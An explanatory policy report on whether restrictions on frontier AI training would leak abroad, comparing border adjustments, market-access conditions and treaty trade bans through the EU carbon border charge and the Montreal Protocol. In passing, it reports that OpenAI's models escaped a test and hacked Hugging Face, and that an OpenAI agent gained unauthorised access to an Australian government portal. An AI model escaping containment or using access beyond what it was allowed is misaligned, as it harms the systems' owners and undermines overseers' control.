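# Border adjustments and market-access conditions as a response to leakage of AI development

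## What is leakage, and how could it happen in AI development?

When a country's restriction on an activity causes that activity to grow abroad, the growth undoes part of what the restriction achieved. Economists call this leakage. The term is most familiar from climate policy. A government that charges its steelmakers for the carbon dioxide they emit raises the price of domestic steel. Some buyers then switch to foreign steel, some steelmakers build their next plant abroad, and emissions rise in countries without such a charge.

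Governments have used trade instruments against leakage before. The European Union puts a charge on imports of certain carbon-intensive goods. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading in those substances with states outside the treaty.

Restrictions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could run into the same problem. A country might limit the computing power its developers can use to train a model, or require models to pass safety tests before release. Developers in other countries would continue their work, perhaps faster because they faced less competition, and some of the restricted developers might move there.

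### The leakage rate

The ratio in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review of climate research by a United Nations panel, carries over to AI without change:

> leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the restriction ÷ reduction at home

Suppose a rule cuts frontier training at home by 100 units of computing power, and training abroad rises by 30 units because of the rule. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and training worldwide falls by 70 units.

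Measuring leakage means comparing what happened after a rule was introduced with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Foreign AI developers are growing anyway, so much of what happens abroad after a restriction may have nothing to do with it. Climate researchers face the same problem. According to *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, an issue brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, production and investment also shift because of energy prices or growing demand in other regions, which makes it hard to attribute any particular move to a climate rule.

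Pirlot (2024) explains in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* that a leakage rate of 100% would cancel the effect of a domestic measure, and a higher rate would make the measure harmful. Any lower rate leaves a net benefit, though politicians may not see it that way. The brief from Resources for the Future describes a country that cuts 100 tons of emissions while another adds 95, a result unlikely to attract policymakers. If the other country adds 20 or 30 tons, the policy loses a good deal of its efficiency but still does considerable good.

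The IPCC thought leakage rates above 100% unlikely because much of the activity that emits carbon dioxide cannot easily move. In industrialized countries, the energy-intensive industries that trade internationally accounted for 15–20% of carbon dioxide emissions, while sources such as power generation and home heating are much less mobile. This reasoning may not hold for AI, since a developer can train a frontier model on one continent and serve it to users on another. Frontier training has no large immobile share that would limit the leakage rate, though how much training would leave depends on the chips, electricity and staff available elsewhere.

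The 30% figure also leaves out an effect that reduces leakage. Many developers are followers who learn from the papers that leading laboratories publish, from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run), and from the outputs of models they can rent. They also see which approaches worked and avoid paying for the ones that failed. If the leading laboratories in the regulating country slow down, followers abroad have fewer results to copy and slow down too. If this removes 10 units of foreign training, the increase abroad is 30 − 10 = 20 units, the net leakage rate is 20%, and the world total falls by 80 units instead of 70.

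Both numbers are invented, and the 10 would be harder to estimate. It would be large if foreign developers relied mainly on imitation and close to zero if they were at the frontier themselves. If the restriction reduced followers' training by more than it increased everyone else's abroad, the net rate would be negative, and training would fall both at home and abroad. The IPCC similarly cautioned that the simple ratio for carbon misses other cross-border effects, including the spread of learning between regions. For AI, that learning includes safety methods, so followers might also have fewer of those to copy.

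A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but a unit of AI training may be more dangerous in a country with weaker rules. If each of the 20 net units abroad carried twice the risk of a unit at home, they would bring back 40% of the risk that the rule had removed, even though leakage measured in computing power would be only 20%.

### What can move

Laboratories, training runs, computing hardware, staff, investment and customers can each move separately. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, moved training without moving their laboratories. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), they train their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where they can use advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out of China.

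Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks, such as building a website, with little supervision), moved a good deal more when it left Beijing for Singapore in July 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Capacity, a trade publication, reports that the company moved 40 core engineers, out of about 120 employees, and laid off the rest. The timing suggests that the motive was investment. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the US Treasury had just raised questions about an American venture capital firm's $75 million stake in the company.

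The move did not put Manus beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. In December 2025 Meta announced a $2 billion deal to buy the start-up. In April 2026 the Chinese government barred the deal and asked the companies to unwind it. Analysts interviewed for The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* took this as a claim to oversee strategic technology developed in China wherever a firm later settles. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that by August Manus had cancelled the sale and was resuming independent operations. A country may therefore keep some control over a laboratory that leaves, if it is willing to be as heavy-handed as China was.

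Hardware moves more slowly, mostly because developers relocate it by building their next data centre somewhere else. Local opposition in the United States over electricity and water has already led some companies to look abroad. A consultant quoted in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* expects data centres used for training to move abroad more readily than those that answer American users' requests, which need to stay close to those users.

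Leakage can also happen through the chip market, without any company relocating. Pirlot describes a similar effect for fuel, in which a country that burns less oil lowers the world price and others burn more. While advanced AI chips are scarce, those that a restricted developer no longer buys may go to a developer elsewhere. Anti-leakage measures in climate policy do not try to stop leakage through fuel prices, partly because so many other things affect those prices. A charge or condition on imported AI services would not stop chips from going to developers elsewhere either.

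Customers can move most easily, because a business that rents a model over the internet can switch to a foreign provider without moving its staff, premises or data centre.

Leakage is harder for trade policy to address when developers move abroad than when customers switch to foreign providers. A trade measure applies to sales into the regulating country, meaning the country (or the EU) that imposes both the restriction and the measure. If a hospital group there replaces a domestic model with a cheaper foreign one, the government can make the foreign provider bear the same cost or meet the same standard as domestic developers. If a laboratory relocates and sells worldwide, the measure still applies to its sales back home. This weakens the motive for moving, because the laboratory would face the same cost or standard on those sales. But the measure does not apply to the training itself or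 to sales in third countries, and it does not help domestic developers who lose customers in third countries to unrestricted rivals.

### Have AI firms moved because of regulation?

There is little evidence that safety rules drive AI developers abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance were getting around a foreign government's export controls, and Manus wanted American capital. These cases show that firms can overcome the practical obstacles to moving, but not that any firm moved to escape safety rules at home.

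Developers have warned of leakage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against such warnings, cites OpenAI on the danger that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States or Dubai. The companies making these claims have an interest in lighter rules. The paper also questions whether the places that supposedly benefit are so lax. In China, for example, Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

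The best-known threat to leave a market over AI regulation came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, which DW called a U-turn. If OpenAI had withdrawn from the European market, Europeans would have lost a product, but no development would have leaked because the company would have gone on developing its models in the United States.

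In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California. The discussions arose from a dispute over the company's conversion from a nonprofit, however, and a spokesperson said it had no concrete plans to move (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*).

Two large developers responded to AI laws through the courts and the legislature. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado law on high-risk AI systems (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law. But in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the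 hack*).

The German start-up Langdock moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany, despite Europe's reputation for strict rules. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes the move as highly unusual. Austria hopes to attract leading AI laboratories to the EU, and Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, suggests that legal stability has become a selling point as American politics disrupts companies such as Anthropic. One start-up's change of legal seat and one government's hopes are weak evidence, but they count against the assumption that firms always move away from strict rules.

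None of these companies moved a laboratory or a training run to escape a safety rule, but a tougher rule might still cause leakage. Evidence of past carbon leakage is also limited, and Pirlot notes that climate policies may so far have been too weak to cause it. The Colorado law requires disclosure and risk mitigation, whereas a rule that stopped a developer from doing a large share of its training would give that developer a much stronger reason to move.

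### Why harm abroad matters at home

A country can protect itself from many of AI's harms by regulating how AI is used within its borders. If it bars biased hiring software, its job applicants lose little when employers elsewhere keep using it. Catastrophic risk is different because a model can do damage in a country where nobody bought it. Someone abroad might use it to design a pathogen, or its developer might lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that harms may occur outside the country where a system was built or trained.

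Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records a small example. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. Australian rules on Australian developers would not have prevented this.

A country that restricts only its own developers bears the cost of the restriction and still faces whatever risk leaks abroad. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that everyone benefits from safer AI but those who provide it bear the cost, so each country or company is tempted to leave the job to others. Leakage strengthens this temptation because the country that acts may also lose business to those that wait.

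Lost business and leaked risk are separate problems. If customers switch to a foreign provider whose models are equally safe, domestic developers lose business but nobody is in greater danger. Resources for the Future asks policymakers to state which of the two they mean to prevent, because vague talk of leakage can be used to justify measures that only protect domestic industry.

### Three trade instruments

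A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to a cost that domestic producers bear, minus whatever the foreign producer has already paid abroad. Suppose safety rules cost domestic AI developers 10 cents per dollar of sales, and a foreign developer already pays 4 cents under similar rules at home. The foreign developer would owe 6 cents at the border, and after paying, it could sell the same model as before. The charge evens out the cost of regulation but leaves the decision about safety with the foreign developer.

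A market-access condition requires a provider to meet stated requirements before it sells a product or service in a country, with no option to pay instead. Laws on frontier AI already work partly this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes domestic regulation, including the EU's AI Act, as binding on foreign providers only when they sell or operate in the territory. A single country can impose such a condition, and a foreign developer can meet it even if its own government opposes the rule. Developers might then change how they build AI for every market or only for that one, depending on their incentives.

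A treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined, depends on which state is exporting, not on the product. It shuts out careful developers in a non-party along with careless ones until their government joins. The ban therefore puts pressure on governments, whereas a market-access condition puts pressure on firms. The ban also suits the way leakage works under a treaty. As Pirlot shows for emissions, activity that moves between members under a common ceiling does not breach the ceiling, so the leakage that threatens the treaty's aim is growth in activity outside the treaty. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments that fear both the flight of firms and a patchwork of incompatible rules may form similar clubs in AI, harmonizing their rules with like-minded countries, although rival national interests push them towards isolation.

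## How does the EU's carbon border charge work, and does it reduce leakage?

Power stations and heavy industry in the European Union must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments auction some of these allowances and companies trade them, so each tonne emitted has a price. To stop that price from driving steelmakers and cement makers abroad, the EU has long given them most of their allowances free. The free allowances protect European plants, but they also keep much of the carbon cost out of the price of steel, so buyers have little reason to use less steel.

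The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), set out in *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), makes importers pay for the emissions released in making certain goods, at the price set by the EU's own carbon market. The EU intends CBAM to replace the free allowances, so the charge on imports grows as those allowances shrink.

### How an importer works out the charge

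The charge applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt, because those countries take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it.

A company that wants to import steel first applies to its national authority to become an "authorised CBAM declarant". The authority checks that the company can afford its obligations and has no recent record of serious customs or tax offences. Customs officers must refuse covered goods above a small threshold if the importer lacks this status.

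The importer then needs a figure for the goods' embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in producing them. For steel, the figure includes emissions from the mill itself and from making any input materials covered by the charge, but not from generating the electricity the mill used. For cement and fertilisers, it includes emissions from electricity as well.

An importer can use a foreign mill's own emissions measurements once an accredited verifier has checked them, normally after visiting the plant. A mill can share one verified report with all its European customers. An importer without such a report uses a default value, which is the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. Where the country has no reliable data, the default comes from the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions. A mill cleaner than its national average therefore saves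 its customers money by providing a verified report. A much dirtier mill has a reason not to provide one, although the mark-up increases what its customers pay if it doesn't.

Importers pay the charge by buying certificates and surrendering them to the authorities. Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. Its price is the average price of allowances at EU auctions, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. The price for July to September 2026 was €82.32, up from €75.28 in the previous quarter, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026).

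Importers do not need a certificate for every tonne. They make one deduction for the allowances that European producers still receive free, and another for any carbon price already paid abroad:

> certificates owed = embedded emissions − (benchmark × free share) − deduction for carbon prices paid abroad

The benchmark is the emissions per tonne of product that the EU uses to decide how many free allowances a plant gets. The free share is the percentage of those allowances that the EU still hands out in a given year, which is 97.5% in 2026.

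### One shipment of steel

Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil, the steel sheet used in cars and appliances, from India in the third quarter of 2026. The mill supplies no emissions data, so the default value for Indian coil applies, which is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. With the 10% mark-up for 2026, the shipment counts as 4,708 tonnes of emissions. The benchmark is 1.37 tonnes per tonne of steel, and 97.5% of that is still free, which reduces the total by 1,336 tonnes. The importer owes 3,372 certificates, which cost about €277,600, or €278 per tonne of steel. The same calculation at the first-quarter price gives €254.13 per tonne, the figure in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*.

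Now suppose the mill does have a verified figure of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the same benchmark applies. The importer owes only 664 certificates. If the mill has also paid a carbon price in India of €5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €10,000 for the shipment, the importer can deduct that payment. EU rules convert it into certificates at the year's average certificate price, so at an average of €80 the importer deducts 125 certificates.

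| | Default value | Verified emissions | Verified emissions and a carbon price paid in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted (tonnes) | 4,708 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deduction for free allowances | 1,336 | 1,336 | 1,336 |
| Deduction for foreign carbon price | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| Certificates owed | 3,372 | 664 | 539 |
| Cost at €82.32 each | €277,600 | €54,700 | €44,400 |

The mill's emissions, its carbon payment and the €80 average are invented, but the gap between the first two columns is realistic. EUROMETAL reports that using actual emissions data could cut the bill by up to a factor of five, so in the first year the quality of the mill's paperwork can affect the charge more than anything else about the shipment.

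A European mill with the same emissions would also have to buy about 664 allowances, because it would get the other 1,336 free. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the free share falls to 90% in 2028, 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034. The importer with verified emissions would then owe all 2,000 certificates, or about €164,600 at today's price, three times the 2026 bill.

The schedule may not be kept, because the European Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market and a draft by the European Parliament's lead negotiator would both increase free allocation. Neder (2026) criticises both in *EU ETS amendments*, a paper for the climate campaign group Sandbag. The border charge must reflect whatever European producers get free, so increasing free allocation automatically reduces the charge on imports.

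### Where the scheme stands at the end of 2026

From October 2023 to December 2025, importers only had to report their emissions. They have owed the charge on their imports since 1 January 2026, but they cannot buy the certificates to pay it until February 2027. Nobody has paid yet, so companies can only have responded to the prospect of the charge. The first declarations are due on 30 September 2027. Importers who surrender too few certificates will pay a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation (Mondaq (2026)), and will still owe the missing certificates. The Commission must report on the charge's effects, including leakage, before January 2028.

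In October 2025 the EU exempted importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, though the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. The Commission expected this to free about 90% of importers from the scheme. The charge still applies to about 99% of emissions because large importers account for nearly all the tonnage. The Commission must adjust the threshold if that share of emissions falls. An importer who artificially splits shipments to stay under the limit commits a serious infringement.

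A harder problem is that the charge protects steelmakers but gives the manufacturers who buy their steel a reason to move abroad. A European maker of metal furniture pays more for steel, whether domestic or imported, while a foreign competitor can make the same furniture from untaxed steel and ship it to the EU without paying the charge.

On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and the Parliament agreed to close part of this gap by adding 417 product categories from January 2028. To be chosen, a category must meet three criteria: carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (SteelOrbis, *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*). The change would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The deal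 still needs formal adoption (Shah and Meijer 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*).

It would also let the Commission temporarily exempt goods after unforeseen events that severely harm the EU market, or when prices in the EU keep rising. From July 2028, foreign sellers would owe certificates for online orders of any size, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. The longer list and the online rule make the charge harder to avoid, but the exemptions give companies a reason to lobby whenever steel becomes expensive.

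### How much leakage does a border charge prevent?

No payments have been made yet, so the evidence comes from economic models. Most divide the world economy into regions and industries, impose a carbon price on some regions, and calculate how production, trade and fuel use would change. Researchers then run the model again with a border adjustment to estimate how much leakage the adjustment removes.

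Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without a border adjustment, leakage rates mostly ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With one, they ran from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. Some of that difference arose because the studies modelled different policies. After allowing for this, they found that the adjustment lowered the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points.

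*The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared results from twelve models of the same policy and found a smaller effect. The mean leakage rate was 12% without border adjustment and 8% with it. Rates without adjustment ranged from 5% to 19% across the models, but the adjustment generally removed about a third of the leakage.

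The United Nations trade body UNCTAD modelled the EU's plan in *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021). At a carbon price of $44 a tonne, the charge would cut leakage from 13.3% to 5.2%, but would lower world carbon dioxide emissions by only about 0.1%. The Asian Development Bank's *Asian Economic Integration Report 2024* (2024) likewise estimated that adding the charge to a European carbon price of €100 would reduce emissions by less than 0.2%, compared with the same price and no charge.

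A policy can remove most of the leakage and barely affect world emissions, because leakage is small to begin with. Suppose the EU's carbon price cuts European emissions by 500 million tonnes a year. Leakage would add 66.5 million tonnes abroad at a rate of 13.3% without the border charge, and 26 million at a rate of 5.2% with it. The charge would therefore prevent about 40 million tonnes of emissions a year, roughly 0.1% of the world total of some 38 billion.

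Results from more recent trade models are no more encouraging for border taxes used alone. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) derives the border taxes that would work best in a model of many countries and industries, rather than evaluating the EU's actual charge. It finds that even these taxes would achieve a small fraction of the emissions reduction that a worldwide carbon tax could. A climate club, whose members penalise trade with outsiders more broadly, did much better in the same model.

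Some leakage remains in all of these models, mainly because border charges do not address leakage through fuel prices, which also affects industries that sell nothing to the EU.

The estimates also call for caution because they generally compare a border charge with no protection at all, whereas the EU is replacing one form of protection with another. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in trade data from 2004 to 2011, when carbon prices were low and industry received most of its allowances free. If free allowances were already preventing most of the leakage, replacing them with a border charge can reduce leakage only a little further. The main benefit may be that Europe can charge its own industry the full carbon price without driving much of it abroad, which would hardly show up in a comparison of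 leakage rates before and after the change.

### Have other countries adopted carbon prices in response?

The charge could have a larger effect if it persuaded other governments to price carbon themselves. The deduction for foreign carbon prices gives them a financial reason to do so. If India collects €10,000 in carbon charges on a shipment of steel, the importer owes the EU about €10,000 less. The exporter's total cost hardly changes, but the money goes to the Indian government.

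*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (SteelOrbis, November 2026) describes the rules for this deduction. The foreign scheme can be a tax or a mandatory trading system, but it must bind producers and apply equally to domestic sales and exports. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after subtracting free allowances, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier must confirm the payment, unless the importer uses a default carbon price that the Commission publishes for the country. Producers who meet part of their obligation with international carbon credits can count them for no more than 10% of their emissions.

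These conditions stop a government from claiming the money by taxing only the steel bound for Europe, or by collecting a carbon tax and quietly refunding it. They also weaken the incentive to price carbon. A country that sells a tenth of its steel to the EU has to price the emissions from all its steel to keep the revenue on that tenth, and its own builders and carmakers will bear much of the cost.

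The recognised schemes include those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but a scheme's place on the list is weak evidence that the EU charge caused it. South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015 and the United Kingdom's in January 2021, both before the Commission proposed the border charge. In 2025 China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium, which the EU charge covers, but Chinese officials had planned years earlier to include heavy industry. India adopted its trading scheme in 2023, within weeks of the EU regulation, but built it on an energy-efficiency scheme from 2012.

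Turkey is the strongest case for the claim that the charge leads other countries to price carbon. It sells a lot of steel and other covered goods to the EU, and its government published a plan for adapting to European climate policy in 2021. It passed the law behind its carbon market in 2025, when EU importers were already reporting emissions. But Turkey also hopes to join the EU and has its own climate target, so the charge was probably one of several motives.

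The charge seems to have influenced when some countries acted and which industries they chose, but it is too early to say that it has reduced emissions much. A country whose new carbon market gives away nearly all its allowances has a carbon price on paper, but its steelmakers pay almost nothing. Because of the rule on free allowances, EU importers who buy their steel also get almost no deduction from the charge, which should put some pressure on governments to make steelmakers pay a real carbon price.

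### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

A producer can reduce the charge on its exports without lowering its emissions. Suppose a company owns two mills, each making a million tonnes of steel a year. The older one emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the newer one, which melts scrap in electric furnaces, emits 0.5. The company sells a million tonnes to the EU, half from each mill, and the rest elsewhere. Once the charge applies, it supplies the EU entirely from the newer mill and sells the older mill's steel elsewhere.

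The average emissions of the company's exports to Europe fall from 1.35 tonnes to 0.5, but its total emissions stay at 2.7 million tonnes a year. The company has met the European standard on its European sales and carried on as before elsewhere. This is selective compliance, usually called resource shuffling in climate policy.

Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes the member states' proposed rules against "harmful resource shuffling". The rules would cover producers that control several sites, deliberately send their cleanest output to the EU, have no plan to clean up the rest, and face no comparable carbon price. For high-risk products and countries, the importer would have to show that no shuffling of this kind had taken place. The December deal includes measures against shuffling, but the EU has not yet published the final text.

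Such a rule will be hard to enforce because it depends on a company's intentions and on its plans for plants that sell nothing to Europe. It also applies to producers with several sites, but a market can produce the same result without any one company arranging it. This happens if European buyers switch to a clean mill and its former customers switch to a dirty one.

The EU could remove the advantage of shuffling by charging every mill in a country according to the national average. But then a mill that invested in cleaner furnaces would save its customers almost nothing, so the charge would stop rewarding that investment. Published estimates of leakage do not settle how serious shuffling is, because most models give each country's steel industry a single average emissions level. This leaves no cleaner mills for exporters to choose from, so the models may overstate what the charge achieves.

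### Exports and rules without a price

The charge also does not help European producers when they sell abroad. A European steelmaker that exports to Egypt pays for its emissions and gets no refund, while Egyptian competitors may pay nothing for theirs. Free allowances used to help with exports as well as domestic sales, so this gap widens as the EU phases them out. The regulation only requires the Commission to review the risk every two years and, where appropriate, to propose a remedy compatible with World Trade Organization law. Russia has already challenged the charge at the WTO.

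Another gap is that importers can't deduct what producers spend to comply with regulations that don't price emissions. The European Union regulation defines a carbon price as money paid through a tax, levy or fee, or for allowances in a trading system. Suppose steelmakers in two countries each spend €60,000 on climate policy for every 1,000 tonnes of steel. One country collects the money as a carbon tax, and the importer can deduct all of it. The other makes its mills install equipment that cuts emissions from 2 tonnes to 1.8 tonnes per tonne of steel. The importer then declares 200 fewer tonnes of emissions, which saves about €16,500, but gets no credit for the rest of the cost.

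The EU's charge gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad, but not for the cost of complying with other foreign climate regulations. This is defensible for carbon, because officials can check a payment more easily than they can estimate what each regulation cost. Leaving out regulations would be a far more serious problem for AI, since safety rules mostly require tests and safeguards and seldom set a price.

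### What the design depends on

The charge works as well as it does because carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes, and a tonne does the same damage whichever plant emits it. The importer can therefore calculate the charge by multiplying tonnes emitted by a price. That price comes from the EU's carbon market, which produces one every week. European companies pay it too, so the charge is easier to defend as equal treatment than if the EU had set a price specially for foreigners.

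The charge also needs a point at which it can be collected. Steel arrives at a port with a customs declaration that states its type, weight and origin, and officers can stop it if the importer is not authorised. The importer has a legal presence in the EU, so the authorities can fine it. Even so, the EU has had to write rules against avoiding the charge by splitting shipments, altering products slightly to change their customs code, or selling through online platforms.

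The EU needs foreign plants to cooperate in measuring their emissions. It cannot compel an Indian steel mill to admit an inspector, so it uses the default values to make refusal expensive. This works only if officials can estimate a reasonable default from public data, and if European sales matter enough to the mill's owners that they want a lower bill.

A producer's incentive to cut emissions depends on how much of its output goes to the EU and how easily it can separate that output from the rest. A company with a single mill that sells mainly to the EU has to clean up the mill or pay the charge, while a company with many mills and many other customers can send the EU its cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere.

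## What did the Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-parties do?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that do not burn. By the 1980s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. But they drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

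In September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries promised to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and members later tightened the target to an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used few CFCs had until 2010.

Leakage could easily have ruined a treaty that only some countries joined. Chemical companies could build CFC plants in the countries that stayed out, and a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes. The negotiators therefore included Article 4, which restricts trade with non-parties. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) identifies two purposes for the restrictions: to bring every country into the treaty, and to stop the industry from moving to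 any that stayed out.

### What Article 4 restricted

From January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect, members had to ban imports from non-parties. The ban first applied to the chemicals themselves, namely the main CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used to fight fires. A CFC maker that moved to a non-party could no longer supply its old customers in member countries.

The 1987 text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), was less strict about exports. It barred only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. Rich members could go on exporting, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption, which the treaty limited and defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 1,000 tonnes and exported 200 would have consumed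 800 tonnes if the buyer was a member, but 1,000 if the buyer was a non-party. To stay within the same limit, it would have to use 200 tonnes less at home when it sold to a non-party. In 1990 members agreed to ban all exports of the main CFCs and halons to non-parties from January 1993.

The next paragraph of Article 4 covers products containing the chemicals. Without it, a factory in a non-party could have filled refrigerators with CFCs and shipped them to members, much as a foreign furniture maker can use untaxed steel and sell to the EU without paying the carbon charge. Members listed six categories of goods, including refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, fire extinguishers and insulation panels. The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. They never drew up lists for the chemicals they later added to the treaty. The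 main producers had joined by then, and members expected to phase out those chemicals before a product ban could start.

Members also had to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using CFCs, and could not offer new subsidies or credits for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt.

Members could trade with a non-party if a meeting of the members found that it was making the required cuts and obeying the trade rules, and it had submitted data to prove this. A government that objected to joining the treaty could therefore keep its trade, so the ban penalised states for failing to cut CFCs and not simply for refusing to sign. A company could not qualify for the exemption on its own, because its whole country had to comply.

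Under the current text, published as UNEP's *Article 4*, a treaty member that has not accepted the controls on a substance also counts as a non-party for trade in that substance. This gave members a reason to ratify each amendment, but many were slow to do so. By late 1997, 163 states had ratified the protocol, but only 72 had ratified the amendment agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

### Products made with CFCs

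Manufacturers also used CFCs to make many products that contained none by the time they left the factory. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them, and food companies used them for flash-freezing. Article 4 required members to decide within five years whether they could ban or restrict imports of such products from non-parties. Such a restriction would have been a process-based condition, meaning a rule about how a product is made rather than about its properties.

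In 1993 the treaty's panel of technical and economic experts advised against it. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, at great expense, but CFCs used to clean electronics left nothing to detect. The range of products was huge, and each involved only a tiny amount of the chemicals. The panel concluded that the cost of checking them would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

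Members accepted this advice. In UNEP's *Decision V/17* they called a ban "not feasible" for the time being and asked the panel to review the question regularly. UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* also records a warning that such restrictions might be hard to justify under world trade rules if officials could not determine which products they applied to. In 1997, members extended the trade ban to methyl bromide, a pesticide, but did not include a clause on products made with it. Officials had no practical way to tell whether a shipment of fruit had been fumigated.

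The experts had looked for evidence in the product itself. The EU's carbon charge instead relies on records that a verifier checks at the foreign plant, and it applies a default value to plants without records. A similar scheme for electronics would have needed factory inspectors in countries that had refused to join the treaty. AI that a manufacturer uses to make a product, or builds into it, can be just as hard to identify at the border.

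### Why outsiders had a reason to join

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the ban as creating a tipping point. Once enough countries had joined, every country still outside would do better by joining.

Suppose a state loses 9 by joining, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts, and an outsider loses 2 for each member that bars its trade. When there are four members, an outsider loses 8 and stays out, but when there are five, it would lose 10, so it joins. It becomes the sixth member, which raises the next outsider's loss to 12, and so on until every state has joined.

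The same arithmetic can make a small treaty collapse. If one of four members leaves, it faces bans from only three others, so it loses 6 but saves 9 and is better off leaving. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, full membership and no membership.

This simple version leaves out the loss to a new member when it must stop trading with the remaining outsiders. Suppose there are ten identical states, and losing a trading partner lowers a state's payoff by 2, whichever side imposes the ban.

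| Members already in the treaty | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining, simple version | Cost of joining, including trade lost with remaining outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The tipping point rises from five members to seven. A state that joins early gives up trade with most of the world, but this loss shrinks to almost nothing as membership grows, so each state has a reason to wait for others to join first.

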